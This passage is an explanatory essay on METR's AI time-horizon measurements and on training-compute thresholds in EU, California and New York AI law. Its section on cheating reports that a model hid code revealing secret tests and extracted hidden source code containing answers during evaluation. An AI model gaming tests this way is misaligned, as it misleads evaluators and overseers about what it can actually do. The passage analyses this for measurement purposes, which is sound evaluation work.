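Claude Opus 4.6, a model that Anthropic released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes, as METR reported in a research note the following month. Its 80% horizon was about 70 minutes. (The note gives a corrected value of 1 hour 16 minutes and describes it as 9% higher.) These two numbers are enough to find the slope. At 80%, 1/p − 1 is 1/4, so

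70 = 719 × (1/4)^(1/β)

1/β = ln(719/70) / ln 4 ≈ 1.68

and β is about 0.60. At 95%, 1/p − 1 is 1/19, and the horizon is 719 × (1/19)^1.68, or about five minutes. The same calculation for 99% gives about 19 seconds.

| Required success rate | Time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours |
| 80% | 70 minutes |
| 95% | 5 minutes |
| 99% | 19 seconds |

The task length this model can handle is more than a working day for someone who can throw away half the results, but only a few minutes for someone who needs it to be right 19 times out of 20.

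The last two rows are rough because they depend on the short-task end of the curve, which fits the data badly. The formula predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, but systems occasionally fail easy ones. A few such failures flatten the whole curve, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon. METR tested this by recalculating Opus 4.6's horizons as if it had passed every run on tasks shorter than 15 minutes. Although this improved the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours. Calculated from horizons of 9 hours and 2 hours, the 95% horizon is about 22 minutes instead of five.

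METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and one broken task could distort the result. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend to those at 50% and 80%, which is plausible but hard to check for the same reasons.

A system with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length can succeed consistently at some of them and fail consistently at others. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian reanalyzed METR's data and found that all of an AI's attempts at a task had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% that METR's curve would have predicted if the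 attempts had been independent. A second try therefore helps less than one might expect, but an employer who learns which tasks a system can do may get much better than 50% reliability from it.

### How a time horizon differs from t-AGI

A system with a 50% horizon of one day isn't necessarily a one-day AGI, because METR and Ngo make different comparisons:

| | t-AGI | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
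| Tasks | Most cognitive tasks | Mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity |
| Pass mark | Success on most tasks | Success in half of attempts |
| Standard | Doing better than most experts can in time t | Completing the task well enough to pass an automatic check |
| Humans | Experts, who may know the subject intimately | Skilled people who are new to the project |
| Group size | One expert at a time, or n people in (t,n)-AGI | One person at a time |

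The narrow range of tasks is the most serious difference. A law firm, for example, can't use a time horizon to infer how long a legal task the system can complete.

A time horizon also sounds more impressive than it is because the humans used for comparison lack background. METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knows the code might need only 20 minutes, so a system with a two-hour horizon may save the existing team very little time.

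The 50% pass mark is less lenient than it seems. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken by people who succeeded, and about half of them took longer. Suppose ten experts try a task, seven succeed, and the geometric mean of their times is two hours. With a strict two-hour limit, only three or four of the ten would have finished, unless the deadline made them work faster. A system that succeeds half the time would therefore do better than the typical expert under Ngo's time limit, at least if the quality of the work is the same. A 50% horizon of t may be a fair stand-in for t-AGI on tasks that are simply passed or failed. It is a poor one for tasks like writing a legal opinion or designing an app, where Ngo wants the system's work to be better than the experts' and not just good enough.

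METR never compares a system with a team, so its results provide no value of n.

### Results from 2025 to November 2026

METR developed the measure because AI agents seemed to have more trouble stringing many actions together than with any single step (*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, 2025). Ngo used time as his scale for the same reason. In the first results, which covered models from 2019 onwards, the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model in early 2025, had a horizon of 56 minutes. METR pointed out at the time that such models couldn't reliably handle even fairly low-skill computer work, such as the work of a remote executive assistant.

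METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* describes how the suite grew from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026. METR added 73 tasks. It also removed 15 and revised 53, mainly because some had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or easy ways to cheat. The number of tasks that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed humans on only five of these and estimated the times for the rest.

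Changing the tasks changed the results for the same models. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while the horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. Because horizons fell for older models and rose for newer ones, growth since 2023 looked faster, with a doubling time of 131 days instead of 165. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out that the new suite doesn't independently confirm the old one, because the two share 155 tasks.

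METR also changed the software it used to run the tests. On the original tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 122 minutes with the old software and 164 with the new, while OpenAI's o3 dropped from 94 to 78. METR attributes most of the overall change in its estimates to the new tasks and to chance. On the new suite, it found very little difference between the old and new software for the three models it tested with both.

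METR estimates the uncertainty of each horizon by repeatedly resampling its tasks and runs and refitting the curve. For Claude Opus 4.5, the January suite gave a horizon of 320 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval of 170 to 729 minutes. If a contract set the threshold at four hours (240 minutes), this model would pass on the central estimate but not on the lower end of the interval, so the contract would have to specify which one counts.

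By spring 2026, METR's suite had too few long tasks to measure the best models reliably. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a forecast by a member of METR's staff, reports that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and four of them reliably. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The suite had no tasks longer than about 30 hours, so there was very little data at the long end of the curve, and a few tasks could change the result greatly. Without the publicly available tasks, for example, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from nearly 12 hours to a little over seven, almost entirely because of the RE-Bench problems. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained the model on the public tasks, and METR suspects the difference just shows how much a handful of tasks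 can affect the estimate.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* shows how severe the problem can get. It tested the model on other tasks and made it answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning first. The model scored at least 98% on ten of the 37 benchmarks. The usual curve put its 50% horizon on short-answer questions at about two and a half hours. That estimate dropped to 19 minutes when the testers added ten imaginary benchmarks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed the model would fail them all. They settled on a range of eight minutes to an hour. One commenter asked what justified the assumption of total failure, and the testers replied that the model already did badly on some much shorter puzzles. The assumption is reasonable, but the imaginary results largely determined the estimate.

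METR's update of 20 November 2026 added much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". Citing the technology news site The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

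Models did worse on tasks where success depends on judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems and had its researchers score the designs. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, an improvement on those of a year earlier, which were "clearly below the bar", though presumably a design can meet that standard and still not be worth using.

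### How fast the horizon is growing

In 2023 Ngo guessed that t would grow tenfold every 18 months. This is the same as doubling every 165 days, which happens to be exactly the rate METR's first suite gave for models since 2023. Later estimates are faster:

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| METR, 2019–2025, first suite | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| METR, since 2023, first suite | 165 days | 4.6 times |
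| METR, since 2023, January 2026 suite | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| METR, since 2024, January 2026 suite | 89 days | 17 times |
| METR, November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 10 times |
| Ngo's guess in 2023 | 165 days | 4.6 times |

The March 2023 version of GPT-4 had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes on the January suite. At Ngo's rate, this would have grown to about 12.5 hours by September 2026. If GPT-6 Astra's horizon was about 40 hours by then, the horizon grew about three times as much as his guess implied. That is a good forecast for a period in which the horizon grew several hundredfold, though Ngo was guessing about most cognitive tasks and METR measured mostly software tasks.

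The fastest rate of growth may not last. *METR Time Horizons*, a forecast based on the January suite, estimated growth at about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts, made up a sizeable share of spending on computation. A company can quickly multiply a small training budget, but not one that already uses much of its computing capacity. METR's November figure is still about tenfold a year, so there was no clear sign of the slowdown by then.

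If the horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months from 40 hours in September 2026, it would reach 2,000 hours, about a working year, around May 2028. At Ngo's rate it would take until spring 2029. Such a horizon would be very difficult to measure, because timing just three experts on one 2,000-hour task would take three years of skilled labour, and the models would have improved several times over before the experts finished. Measurements of longer horizons will therefore probably rely even more on estimates of human time than current ones do.

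### When the system cheats

In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and couldn't settle on a horizon at all. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard harness, as METR (2026) reports. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The horizon depended almost completely on what METR did with such runs:

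| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Excluding the attempts in which the model cheated left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. The upper end of the resulting interval is more than five working years.

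METR's usual rule is to count cheating as failure. This makes sense for a customer, who gets nothing useful from a program that only tricks the tests. But it mixes up capability and propensity, because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to do it honestly. For a safety threshold, 11.3 hours could therefore be too low. Counting cheats as successes makes the opposite mistake, since finding the answer in a hidden file is no evidence that the model could have worked it out. (It is evidence of a different ability, which a security team might well worry about.)

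METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. It instead used other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. It also noted that the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats. A tester might get a better measurement by clarifying the rules and rerunning the affected tasks, though a model may still break clear rules.

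### Errors in the human times

METR fits its curve as if the length of each task were known exactly, but the lengths are uncertain. In a March research note, METR estimates that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of about three of a task's true length. For researchers' estimates, which METR uses when it has no human times, the factor is four. The largest values in noisy data tend to be overestimates, so the longest tasks are probably shorter than their labels. METR finds that correcting for this might lower Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 25–40%, though the size of the correction is very uncertain.

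Leaving out failed human attempts has the opposite effect. Someone who gives up after six hours would have needed longer than that, so counting only successful attempts makes a task look shorter. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failures raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If every task were really half as long as METR thought, every horizon would be halved, but the growth rate would stay the same.

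ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out that METR gave the hardest tasks to its best people. If it did, those tasks would look too short and METR's estimates of the strongest models' horizons would be too low, so horizons would have grown faster than METR reported.

METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than any of these corrections. It often accounts for a factor of two in both directions, and the published confidence intervals include it. At the latest rate, a factor of two changes the forecast date for crossing a threshold by only 3.6 months. It matters more for a contract that depends on whether a particular model has crossed the threshold, because an error of that size could change the answer.

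### Work outside the test suite

Time horizons differ greatly between kinds of work. METR found similar exponential growth in several other domains, but with horizons of different lengths, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. When GPT-6 Astra was tested without written reasoning, its horizon on the benchmarks with usable results ranged from 15 seconds for a type of number puzzle to 2.6 hours for monitoring AI agents for sabotage.

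In some domains the method hardly works, because how long a task takes people is a poor guide to whether an AI can do it. METR found this for questions about videos, and Nguyen and Fithian cite a 2026 study that found a weak relationship across a broad range of job tasks. In such a domain, the line relating success rate to task length is nearly flat, so a slight improvement in the system can greatly change the horizon, which is the task length where the line crosses 50%.

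Growth may also be faster in software than elsewhere. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by the research group Epoch AI, found acceleration in three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in these fields automatically, which makes the fields well suited to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on work whose quality is harder to check.

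*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projected horizons with data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as the horizon on OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as the horizon on Google's. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI found its models did worse on tasks its employees assigned them than on METR's original suite.

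Naam inferred each model's projected METR horizon from its score on a separate index of AI capabilities, so part of the gap could come from that conversion. But a factor of 33 is too large to dismiss. If horizons double every 3.6 months, the horizon on real work would be about 18 months behind the projections. The delay could be longer, because Naam also found that the horizon on OpenAI's internal work grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than projected.

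METR had already acknowledged much of this. It says that its tasks are "cleaner" than real work, which usually involves other people and rarely has success criteria that a program can check. In its first paper, METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and in later work it found that performance dropped substantially when people judged the result as a whole. For these reasons, METR denies that an eight-hour horizon would mean AI could automate all jobs. These caveats are a good defence of METR, but they don't justify using its chart to predict when AGI will arrive.

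### Equal steps that are not equally hard

In fitting its curve, METR assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. In October 2026 Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption with METR's results for 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks. They replaced the straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve that was the same for every system.

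The average difficulty of tasks for AI rose steadily with the time they take a person over most of the range, but barely changed between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

To test their curve, Nguyen and Fithian fitted it to some families of tasks and used it to predict the results on others. It was more accurate than METR's approach on all 12 measures. Much of the improvement came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, most of them from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest systems the old and new curves nearly coincide, so the reanalysis barely changes the recent figures and mainly affects how much progress the earlier part of the chart represents.

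Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend. They calculated an ability score for each system that doesn't depend on converting difficulty into minutes. Once rescaled, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own improved horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of relative ability even where its labels in minutes are wrong.

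METR had tried flexible curves in its March research note, but it fitted a separate curve to each system and found no improvement. Nguyen and Fithian think this was probably because separate fitting left each curve with too little data. METR also acknowledges in the note that human time is "a very imperfect proxy" for how difficult a task is for a model.

The flat stretch matters for thresholds because there could be others beyond 30 hours, where there is too little data to detect them. If one-week and one-month tasks turned out to be almost equally hard for AI, a system could go from one threshold to the other with very little improvement, and a company that had planned its safeguards around the usual doubling time would have much less warning than it expected. On a steep stretch, progress could appear to stop even though systems were still improving. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability*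 that every existing measure of AI capability has this problem, because none has units that always represent the same amount of improvement. If so, a time horizon can still show which of two systems is better at this kind of task, but a horizon twice as long doesn't mean that a system is twice as capable.

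## Using training computation as a threshold

Nobody can measure a model's time horizon until the model exists, and the result depends on the choice of tasks. Legislators have mostly preferred a number that a developer can work out before training begins. Laws in the European Union, California and New York all use training compute, measured in FLOP, to identify the models that need extra attention.

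The reasons for using training compute as a threshold are largely practical. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how the Commission applies the EU's AI Act, point out that training compute combines model size and the amount of training data in one number that developers can estimate fairly easily. Developers also have to reserve chips and money long before a large training run, so they know roughly how much compute it will use before there is a model to test. The Commission considered it unworkable to list every ability that makes a model general. It calls compute "an imperfect proxy" for generality and capability, but the most suitable one at present.

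### Scaling laws

Compute would be useless as a threshold if it had nothing to do with ability. The best evidence that it does comes from scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to many training runs that predict how models improve as they grow. One that DeepMind researchers published in 2022 is

L = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

where:

- L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next piece of text.
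- N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model.
- D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data.
- 1.69 is the loss that would remain however large the model and its data became, because text is never perfectly predictable.

Increasing N or D always lowers the loss, but by less each time. Either increase requires more compute, so a developer who uses more compute sensibly can expect a better model.

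The link between loss and useful ability is much looser. The formula gives a loss of about 1.86 for a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, and 1.82 for one with 405 billion parameters trained on 15.6 trillion. The larger model needs six times as much compute to reduce the loss by 2%, and the formula can't be used to predict whether that reduction is enough to turn a failed chemistry exam into a pass. Genewein and colleagues report that scaling laws have predicted improvements in capability very well over a limited range, but that simple versions sometimes fail.

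A model trained with a thousand times as much compute as another is almost certainly more capable, but a factor of two or three is weak evidence of greater capability. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 was trained with less compute than OpenAI's earlier GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 did better on most tests. According to the explanatory text in the European Commission's *Recital 111*, the Act's thresholds should be "strong predictors" of generality, capability and risk. Compute is a strong predictor when the models are generations apart, but not when they are close rivals.

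### Estimating the total

For a language model that uses all its parameters on every token, training compute is approximately

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

The two models above give

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

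These are roughly the sizes of two of Meta's Llama 3 models from 2024. The 70-billion-parameter model is above the EU's threshold for a general-purpose model (10^23) but below its threshold for systemic risk (10^25). The 405-billion-parameter model is above both but below the 10^26 used in American rules. It would have to be trained on about 41 trillion tokens to reach 10^26.

A threshold based on model size alone would classify some models differently. In one of the Commission's examples, a model with 600 million parameters exceeds the 10^23 FLOP threshold because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens, which took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. Another model has 3.8 billion parameters but falls below the threshold, at 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

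For mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on each token, the formula should count only the parameters used. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, uses 50 billion per token and trains on 15 trillion tokens. Its training compute is about 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Counting all the parameters would give 9 × 10^25, which is 20 times too high and would wrongly put the model above the EU's systemic-risk threshold.

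Developers can also estimate compute from their hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. The last factor is easy to forget. A run that would exceed the American threshold at peak speed, with 1.7 × 10^26 operations, falls below it, at 6.9 × 10^25, if the chips average 40% of that speed.

The Commission accepts any method the developer believes is accurate to within 30%. If a developer estimates 9 × 10^24, the true total could therefore be anywhere from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.2 × 10^25, so a developer this close to the 10^25 threshold has to keep monitoring the total.

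The Commission's general rule is to count toward the threshold all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including later fine-tuning. If a developer privately generates 100 training examples and keeps the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. Compute used for safety testing doesn't count, and neither does compute used for failed experiments that researchers only learned from.

### What crossing a threshold triggers

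| Rule | Threshold | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose model | 10^23 FLOP, and the model generates language, or images or video from text | Technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data | Applies since August 2025, with fines since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10^25 FLOP | Notifying the Commission, evaluating the model, reducing risks, reporting serious incidents, cybersecurity | Same dates |
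| US executive order of 2023 | 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Reporting training plans, security measures and safety-test results to the government | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations | A public report with each new model and reports of critical safety incidents; a published safety framework if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | Applies since January 2026 |
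| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 operations, and annual revenue above $500 million | A published safety framework and reports of safety incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

A developer with a model trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP therefore has extra duties in Europe but none under the two state laws. Congress has not replaced the federal order, though several bills are pending.

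The EU's lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP is only an indication that a model is general-purpose. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even if its developer used 10^24 FLOP to train it, and a model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP can count as general-purpose if it is unusually versatile.

The threshold of 10^25 FLOP has stronger legal effects. The Act presumes that any general-purpose model above it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will, which can be before training has finished. The developer may argue that its model is not among the most advanced, but it has to supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission will not accept the argument that safeguards make the model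 safe, because the classification determines whether the developer has a duty to have safeguards.

The Commission had no power to enforce any of this in the first year. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Models on the market before August 2025, including the Llama models above, have until August 2027 to comply.

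In the United States, the 2023 executive order used 10^26 operations as a temporary definition until the Commerce Department wrote a replacement. The department never wrote one, but California adopted the same number in SB 53, which explicitly includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning after the original training run. The law also requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to change the definition.

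New York's law changed more before taking effect. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of compute. Amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul, who signed the Act that December, brought it much closer to California's law and made its main duties depend on a developer's revenue instead of its spending on compute.

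### The same ability for less compute

Better algorithms and data reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that this requirement falls about threefold a year, and a more recent estimate of sixfold. At the slower rate, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take a third as much in a year and

10^26 / 3^3 ≈ 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP

in three years. At the faster rate it will take about 4.6 × 10^23. A model that only just meets California's threshold in 2026 could therefore have an equally capable successor in 2029 that is below even the EU's systemic-risk threshold. The tenfold gap between 10^26 and 10^25 is worth only about 25 months of progress at the slower rate and 15 months at the faster one.

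Meanwhile, the largest training runs have grown about fourfold a year, or 64-fold in three years. A threshold that only the leading model meets in one year will soon apply to many models far behind the leader. A fixed threshold can therefore miss efficient models with abilities that regulators once worried about, while including large models that are no longer exceptional.

LawAI calls this kind of drift "governance misspecification". In the 1990s, regulators had to adjust the American export limit on computers only for faster chips, but regulators who set a compute threshold for AI also have to account for better algorithms.

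Whether legislators should raise or lower the threshold depends on its purpose. Catching every model above a fixed level of danger would require lowering it as algorithms improve, while catching only the most advanced models would require raising it as training runs grow. The EU's definition of high-impact capabilities suggests the second purpose, since it compares a model with the best ones of its time, and the European Commission explicitly says that the definition does not refer to a fixed level of ability. This is an odd basis for a safety rule, because a model that can help an amateur make a dangerous virus doesn't become safer when a rival releases a better one.

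European governments have argued mainly about raising the threshold. Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025) reports that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local companies, and that experts including Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (February 2026) listed a review of the compute threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reports that by April the Commission still hadn't committed to a change, although tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 within months.

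The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act in July but left the threshold at 10^25, as shown in the 27 July text of the European Commission's *Article 51*. That text also requires the Commission to amend the number "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, which it can do without a new law. In principle, this makes the European threshold easier to update than most.

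### Distillation, reinforcement learning and inference

Besides waiting for better algorithms, a developer can reduce training compute through distillation, in which a smaller "student" model trains on the outputs of a larger, existing "parent". Suppose a parent with 405 billion parameters generates a trillion tokens of training text. At two operations per parameter per token, this takes about 8.1 × 10^23 FLOP. Training a student with 8 billion parameters on that text takes another 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP. The Commission's rules count both amounts towards the student's total, which is about 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a tenth of the systemic-risk threshold.

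The student's total doesn't include the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP used to train the parent. This is reasonable, because otherwise every small model that learned from a large one would be assigned the large one's total, however little it had learned. But the student's total can then greatly understate what it can do. New York's legislature tried to address this in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in 2025, which also covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the student's own compute cost more than $5 million. A student as cheap as the one above would probably still not have been covered.

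The EU and California both count computation used for reinforcement learning, but the formula 6 × N × D misses it if D includes only the original training text. Suppose the developer of the 70-billion-parameter model has it write 10 trillion tokens of attempted solutions to problems and then trains it on all of them. Writing the attempts takes 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP and training on them takes 4.2 × 10^24. The total rises from 6.3 × 10^24 to about 1.2 × 10^25, so the model crosses the systemic-risk threshold months after its original training ended, which the developer would miss if it didn't update its original estimate.

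Even when counted correctly, these operations can differ in how they affect a model's abilities. Reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model at programming or mathematics but do little for it at other tasks, so two models trained with the same total compute can have very different abilities, depending on how their developers divided that compute.

If another company does the extra training, the EU applies a separate test. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes its provider, with a provider's duties, only if the modification uses more than one third as much compute as the original training. For the 405-billion-parameter model, one third is nearly 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. A company could add 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP of training, which alone would exceed the systemic-risk threshold, without taking on those duties. The rule spares thousands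 of small companies that adapt existing models, but a fixed upper limit alongside the fraction would have kept such large modifications from being exempt too.

Inference compute doesn't count towards any of these thresholds unless it produces training data. However, it can sometimes substitute for more training, as it did when Ginsburg's programming model reached gold-medal level. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) cautions that the exchange rate between training and inference compute may differ from task to task, so a legislator can't simply add the two together.

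Falling prices make this substitution more important over time. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the compute cost of running a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, an attack that needs $1 million of inference today would cost about $16,000 in three years. A regulator who judges a model harmless because few people can afford to use it at full strength could therefore be wrong about the same model a few years later.

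Inference compute would be hard to include in the threshold itself, because users decide how much to buy, often long after the developer has released the model. The tests that follow are a better place to account for it. Testers can give the model a large compute budget and report how its results change as the budget grows, which would show whether a determined user could get a dangerous ability from the model by buying more compute.

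### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds usually accept most of these criticisms. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* supports using them mainly because they can easily, though imperfectly, identify the systems that deserve more attention. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) similarly treats compute as an "initial filter". On this view, the threshold determines only which models must be tested, and the safeguards a model needs depend on the test results.

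This is a strong defence, because missing a dangerous model is much worse than catching a harmless one. The developer of a harmless model has to do some paperwork and run some evaluations, while a dangerous model that the filter misses may go unexamined until something has gone wrong. The filter also places little burden on almost everyone else, since a university group or a small company can usually tell in five minutes that it is nowhere near 10^25 FLOP.

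Current laws broadly fit this description. They mostly require developers to test and secure their models, make plans and submit reports, and none of them bans a model just for its size. The EU can also exempt harmless models above the threshold and apply the same rules to dangerous ones below it. The cybersecurity duty fits the idea of a filter less well, since developers have to protect a model before anyone knows whether it is dangerous. But that seems sensible, because a thief who copies a model can keep it whatever later tests show.

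A compute threshold protects against dangerous models only if most of them are above it. This is a reasonable assumption for new abilities, because the developers with the most compute have usually reached them first. By the time smaller developers catch up, regulators have had a year or two to study the ability and prepare for it. The assumption becomes less reliable every year for abilities already known to be dangerous, because smaller and smaller training runs can produce them. Compute thresholds are therefore more useful for flagging unfamiliar models than for protecting against known dangers, which need tests for those specific dangers.

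Compute thresholds can also miss specialised models. A model trained only on the sequences of viruses might be dangerous with far less compute than a chatbot. The 2023 US executive order addressed this by setting a threshold a thousand times lower for biological models, but the EU, California and New York have no equivalent, and a model that only produces gene sequences might not count as general-purpose.

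A compute threshold also depends on developers reporting their compute honestly. A developer that estimates 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25, has an incentive not to revise the figure upward. Outsiders can see that a company has a large data centre more easily than they can see how much of it was used to train one model. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter to EU leaders in which The Future Society, CeSIA and others object that the Act's most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. They ask the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, including the compute figures.

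### Alternatives to a compute threshold

One proposed repair is to keep compute but adjust it for progress in algorithms. This gives "effective compute":

effective compute = actual compute × g^t

where g is the yearly gain in efficiency and t is the number of years since a reference date. A model that takes 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP three years after that date has an effective compute of 10^26 if g is 3, so it would meet a threshold of 10^26. If g is 6, the figure is 8 × 10^26. An eightfold disagreement over one model would give lawyers plenty to argue about, and a company's best algorithms are usually secret. A regulator could make a rougher version of the same correction by lowering the threshold on a published timetable.

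Legislators can also base thresholds on a developer's spending or revenue. Spending on compute is easy to audit, and a fixed dollar threshold corresponds to more FLOP as hardware gets cheaper. If a dollar buys 1.5 times as much compute each year, a training run that costs $100 million now will cost about $30 million in three years. A dollar threshold therefore keeps the rule focused on rich developers but makes it worse at catching capable models that are cheap to train. California and New York use revenue, which measures who can afford the paperwork. A well-funded laboratory with a powerful model but no revenue would avoid the heavier duties in California.

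Evaluations measure ability directly, which is what most people wanted to measure. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) describes the Act as regulating general-purpose models according to their capabilities, and Article 51 lets the Commission add benchmarks to the compute threshold. But evaluations come too late to guide precautions during training. They are also circular as an entry condition, because a developer would have to test its model thoroughly to find out whether the law required that testing. They work much better as a second stage, applied to models selected by a measure that takes little effort to apply.

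Finally, a regulator can designate individual models. The European Commission may do this for a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Mishcon de Reya's page *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* reproduces the Act's list of factors, which begins with the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data, and training compute. Another factor is reach, and the Act presumes a high impact once a model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

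Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, examined reach for the Commission's research centre. Reach is a sensible criterion for harms that grow with the number of users, such as a subtle bias in medical advice. It is much less sensible for a model that could help one person build a weapon, and a model that its developer uses only internally has almost no reach.

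A list can cover distilled models, cheap models and models that owe their strength to inference, which no single numerical threshold does. But the regulator needs enough staff and access to notice such models, and a developer's duties begin only when the Commission informs the developer of its decision. The internal plan that included the compute review among the Commission's priorities for 2026 ranked work on the systemic-risk criteria lower. For now, a strong model below 10^25 FLOP gets extra scrutiny only if the Commission happens to look for it.

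## Setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities

A law can use compute to select models for testing, but developers still have to decide what to test for and which results should change their plans. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a safety framework for making these decisions. The frameworks rely mainly on thresholds for specific dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and very little on whether a model is an AGI.

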